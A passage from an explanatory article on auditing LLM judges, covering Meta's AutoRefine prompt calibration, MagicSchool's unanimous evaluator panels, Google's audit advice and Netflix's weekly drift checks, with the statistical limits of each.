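3. For each disagreement, another LLM reads the judge's reasoning next to the outcome and proposes edits to the prompt. It has to pair every new reason to fail a change with a reason to pass one.
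4. A further call applies the edits and keeps the prompt under a length limit.
5. After at most five rounds, a separate validation set decides which version to keep.

The pairing in step 3 stops the judge from drifting towards rejecting everything. For the refund chatbot, an instruction to fail replies that promise a refund after 40 days might be paired with an instruction to pass replies that bluntly refuse such a refund.

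Shahidi and colleagues first tested the loop on tasks with automatic tests, where they could trust the labels. The judge compared the agent's patch with the one engineers had merged, but didn't see the tests. On 85 held-out tasks, 13 of which the agent failed, π rose from 0.36 with the original prompt to 0.60 with the new one. The published rates imply that the new prompt caught about two more failures and raised about four fewer false alarms. With a stricter threshold, the original prompt could catch as many failures as the new one, but it then flagged 20% of the good patches, compared with 5% for the new prompt. The gain was statistically significant each time the researchers reran the judges, though 13 failures are too few to say how large it would be elsewhere.

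### A teacher that can abstain

Outcomes are less trustworthy as labels when they depend on information missing from the judge's input. An engineer may abandon a good change because a colleague has already made the same one, and a judge tuned to that label would learn to reject good code. AutoRefine therefore has a second model, the teacher, review the training labels before the loop starts. The teacher gets the same input as the judge, plus the outcome. If it can explain the outcome from the judge's input, it writes an explanation, which the loop uses when editing the prompt. Otherwise it abstains, and AutoRefine drops the change from the training set. The teacher can also overrule a label, but did so for only 2 of 512 merged or abandoned changes.

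The most informative test removed the merged patch, so the judge saw only the agent's own work. On the 85 validation tasks, the teacher abstained on 12 of the 13 failures and none of the 72 passes. Its reason each time was that the patch looked correct and failed only in the hidden tests.

Two teams of engineers reviewed 56 tasks without knowing the outcomes, spending about five minutes on each. Of 25 failures on which the teacher had abstained, one team missed 23 and the other 22. If neither the teacher nor an engineer can find the fault in the material, the judge probably needs better inputs rather than a better prompt. For example, a judge of refund replies that isn't given the delivery date can't determine whether 30 days have passed, however the 30-day rule is worded.

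But an abstention doesn't prove that a failure is invisible. After tuning without the merged patch, the judge caught 5 of the 13 validation failures, so it caught at least four that the teacher couldn't explain. Its π of 0.35 implies about five false alarms, so roughly half of its flags were right, compared with 15% for random flags. The same tasks helped choose the prompt, which inflates the result. The engineers also missed 10 of the 11 failures that the teacher had explained. Either those faults were hard to spot in five minutes, or knowing the outcome made some explanations too easy to write.

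The teacher is better at removing some wrong labels than others. When Shahidi and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels on 185 real changes, it set aside 13 of the 24 merged changes mislabelled "abandoned", but kept 19 of the 22 abandoned changes mislabelled "merged". It set aside only 16 of the 73 changes correctly labelled "abandoned". Overall, the share of wrong labels fell from 25% to 20%. The designers wanted this bias because they were more worried about losing good changes. A team that cares most about missed failures would need a different teacher prompt.

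On genuine outcomes, the teacher abstained on 60% of changes abandoned after review, 32% of those abandoned as drafts and 5.5% of merged ones. Reviewers' comments partly support its choices. When reviewers gave a reason, they named a problem visible in the code for 13 of the 19 changes the teacher kept and 14 of the 38 it abstained on. Many of the others were duplicates or had gone stale.

### An old judge and a new one

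Meta then used AutoRefine to replace a judge that it had tuned on code from an earlier version of the agent's workflow. Neither prompt had used the following test changes:

| Test changes | Judge | π | Merged changes passed | Abandoned changes failed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 current | Old | 0.16 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 9 | 10 |
| 17 current | New | 0.51 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 9 | 13 |
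| 16 older | Old | 0.50 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 12 |
| 16 older | New | −0.02 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 8 |

The increase from 0.16 to 0.51 comes from three verdicts, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.00 to 0.74. A larger set of 43 current changes gave a gain of 0.31 (0.03 to 0.61), but 26 of them were also used to select the new prompt. Over all 33 test changes, the old judge was right 22 times and the new one 21. Recalibration seems to have fitted the judge to the current workflow without making it a better judge of code in general. This is still useful because the team has to grade the current workflow.

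Outcome labels become less independent of a judge's verdicts once the judge is in use. If engineers can see the verdicts, they may abandon the changes it rejects, and its agreement with outcomes will rise whether or not it was right. To check for this, Shahidi and colleagues looked separately at the 36 of the 43 current changes that predated the old judge's role in the workflow, and the gain on those was slightly larger, at 0.39. The next recalibration will have fewer changes whose outcomes a judge could not have influenced. A team could retain some by hiding the verdicts on a random share of changes.

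### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool, a company whose AI products handle millions of messages from teachers and students each month, had evaluators that flagged so many acceptable responses that analysts had little time for real failures. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) had a second LLM re-examine 140,000 failing verdicts from a six-month period, and it confirmed only 6% of them.

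The team changed 21 evaluators, each of which checks for one kind of failure, such as sycophancy or a factual error. It chose a judge model for each evaluator and ran most evaluators as panels, in which the same model grades a response up to five times and flags it only if every run fails it. The team also made most of the rubrics more lenient. For example, the sycophancy rubric used to fail any response with three phrases of excessive praise close together. Now a response fails only if it has at least five such phrases and the praise crowds out the teaching.

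On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 in the first audit to 88 in the second. The team confirmed 24 of the first set as real failures and 43 of the second, so false flags fell by 99% and precision rose from 0.6% to 49%. The improvement is too large to be due to chance, but these figures overstate how well the new evaluators perform. The team tuned them on the same 2,482 cases, and used fixed rules for part of the first audit but checked every flag by hand in the second. Of the 43 confirmed failures, 30 were cut-off or malformed responses. The 19 evaluators that check for other problems, including safety, tone, teaching and accuracy, raised 58 flags, of which 13 (22%) were right.

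A panel that must be unanimous removes false alarms because its standard rises steeply with each run:

| Chance that a single run fails the response | Flagged by 3 runs | Flagged by 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 0.03% |

Requiring all five runs to flag a failure also removes real failures that are less than obvious. If a single run would flag a failure 80% of the time, the five-run panel misses it about two times in three.

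To guard against this, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 severe failures, and the new evaluators caught all of them. During tuning, the team rejected a softened safety rubric because it passed a response that answered a student's academic question and ignored a sign of distress. But the set provides almost no evidence about ordinary failures that nobody has flagged. The team kept a case only if people found it unambiguous and several LLM judges agreed, which puts nearly all of the 570 in the top row of the table. The evaluators could score perfectly on these cases whether they caught most of the failures in the second row or hardly any. Some evaluators had only 12 severe cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

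There is some evidence that the old evaluators missed failures. They flagged 84% of the test cases, yet the new evaluators led to 19 more confirmed failures. Unless the first audit wrongly dismissed some real failures, the old evaluators missed at least 19. Nobody labelled the 2,410 cases that the new evaluators left unflagged, so it is unknown how many failures they missed.

Randomly checking unflagged responses would show how often the panel misses failures, but because failures are rare, analysts would have to check many responses. If 300 random responses contained no failures, the true rate could still be 1%, or 10,000 in every million. Analysts could look first at responses on which the panel split, which MagicSchool already records at lower priority. Some checks would still have to be random, because the panel stops as soon as one run passes a response. If a single run catches a certain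 failure 80% of the time, the first run will pass it the other 20% of the time, and no split will be recorded.

An auditor has to find out which way a judge errs before choosing how to count its votes, because a rule that suits lenient judges can be wrong for strict ones. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the panel was lenient, and the minority veto mentioned earlier, which flagged an output when as few as 4 of 14 judges rejected it, cut the worst-case error from 17.6% to 2.8%. MagicSchool needed the opposite rule because its judges flagged too many good outputs.

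### Google's three-part audit

Google published its own advice on auditing LLM judges in October 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes three parts:

1. **Internal stability.** The auditor runs the judge several times on the same output and measures how much its scores vary. Large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric.
2. **Agreement with experts.** The auditor compares the judge with human experts using a chance-corrected measure, because a lenient judge looks accurate when most outputs are good.
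3. **Several judges.** Each judge scores one criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. At least two different models also grade the same output, and a growing gap between them warns that one may have deteriorated.

The second part is the most important. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, another Google guide, says that before this, experts should work on the labels until they agree on what passes. An auditor should also report the share of bad replies that the judge catches, because a chance-corrected figure doesn't show it.

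Stability checks and model comparisons can't replace human labels. A judge can repeat the same mistake on every run, and Amazon Science warns that different models can share a mistake. Two models can also drift together, leaving no gap between them. If a gap does appear, people still have to label some outputs to learn which model is wrong.

The advice to give each judge one criterion has better support. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that judges are more lenient about a rule when it is part of a longer list. When Claude Haiku 5.5 checked only a rule against regulated advice, it found that a response about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old broke the rule. When it checked the same response against the whole rulebook, it found no violation. This inconsistency grew with the number of rules in every model tested.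 MagicSchool also had trouble with broad checks, but its checks were too strict rather than too lenient. Five further evaluators that checked whole sets of instructions still flagged between 2% and 21% of the test cases after tuning, so the team left them out of the 21 evaluators. It now favours a separate evaluator for each instruction that matters.

### Drift, and when to audit again

Even a good audit goes out of date, because the judge, the system it grades and the traffic can all change:

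| Change | Example | What the auditor would see |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | A vendor's upgrade cut the pass rate of MagicSchool's factual-accuracy evaluator from 97% to 11% in one day | Different verdicts on old, stored replies |
| Graded system | Meta's agent adopted new workflows, and the old judge's π on current code was 0.16 | The same verdicts on stored replies, but a different pass rate or more disagreement with people on new ones |
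| Traffic | Netflix's catalogue keeps gaining new titles | Disagreements concentrated in the new material |

The stored replies matter most here, because an auditor who keeps a fixed set of them with human labels and regularly reruns the judge on it can detect a change in the judge without any new labelling. MagicSchool's analysts had to investigate before they could tell that the drop to 11% came from the judge and not from the product. People still have to label new items to detect changes in the graded system or the traffic, because a fixed set doesn't reflect them.

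*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the LLM judges Netflix uses to check short messages telling members why they might like a title. A message that fails goes back to the generator with the judge's reason, and Netflix drops it if it still fails after three retries. During experiments, the team audits the judges each week on a sample of about 300 messages, divided by whether the judge accepted them at once, accepted them after revision or rejected them, with extra weight on newer titles. At least three people label each message, which makes 900 or more ratings a week, and the majority label counts as correct.

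The team then scores the judge and each person against the majority. An alert goes out if, on any measure,

judge's score < average human score − 2 × standard deviation of the human scores

Suppose three raters catch 92%, 88% and 84% of the bad messages. The average is 88% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge has to catch at least 80%, which is two standard deviations below the average. If the raters catch 97%, 88% and 79%, the average is the same but the minimum falls to 70%. Kong and colleagues intend this, so that a judge isn't penalised in a week when people also find the messages hard. But one careless rater also lowers the minimum, and a standard deviation from three people is a very rough estimate. A fixed minimum would detect a judge that worsens along with the raters.

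The team applies the rule separately to new titles, where drift is likely to appear first. An alert triggers retuning on the enlarged set of labels. A person must approve the new rubric before it replaces the old one, which Netflix keeps in case it needs to revert. No alert went out in five weeks, so this part of the system hasn't yet been tried in use.

The raters found problems that the scores didn't show. Some messages compared two stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural settings. Others met every criterion but were still confusing. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix revises the guidelines for the raters and the judges together, which also changes the standard for the next audit.

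Kong and colleagues treat a lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the generator has worsened. MagicSchool's incident shows that a change in the judge can cause the same fall, so it is worth rerunning the judge on stored messages before repairing the generator.

An auditor knows about many changes in advance and doesn't need to wait for an alert. A new judge model, a revised prompt, a new version of the chatbot or a new type of request should each lead to a fresh check. After a change to the judge, the check that takes the least work is to label some of the replies on which the old and new versions disagree. For teams that use outcome labels, another warning is that the teacher abstains more often, which suggests that the judge's inputs no longer explain what happens to the work.

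### Results without a control

Netflix's report includes a randomised experiment on tens of millions of members. Those who saw the messages watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them, and had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play. The comparison group saw no messages, so the experiment shows that the whole feature helped slightly but doesn't isolate the judge's contribution. To measure that, Netflix would need a third group that saw messages no judge had filtered.

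The other two companies had no random control. MagicSchool changed models, panels and rubrics together, so the effect of each can't be separated in its figures. In an early trial on three evaluators, going from one run to three cut flags by about 40%, and the team believes the rubrics caused most of the remaining reduction. Meta compared its old and new prompts on the same changes, but it ran each calibration only once, and another run might have produced a better or worse prompt.

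All three teams assessed systems they had built and chose which measures to publish. Outsiders can't repeat the tests, because MagicSchool treats its rubrics as a trade secret and Netflix withholds its criteria. The reports are most convincing on points that a single case can establish, such as that a vendor's upgrade can disrupt a judge overnight. They are much weaker evidence of how much another company would gain from the same methods.

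A company can learn more by comparing its judge's verdicts with the results of its own randomised tests, although noise complicates the comparison. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, works through an example from Spotify's engineering blog in which offline evaluations, often graded by LLM judges, explain 60% of the variation in how product changes affect users. A naive analysis gives 24%, which could lead the company to discard a useful evaluation. Relying on the evaluation instead of running new tests also requires strong assumptions, which are hard to verify and may stop holding as the product changes.
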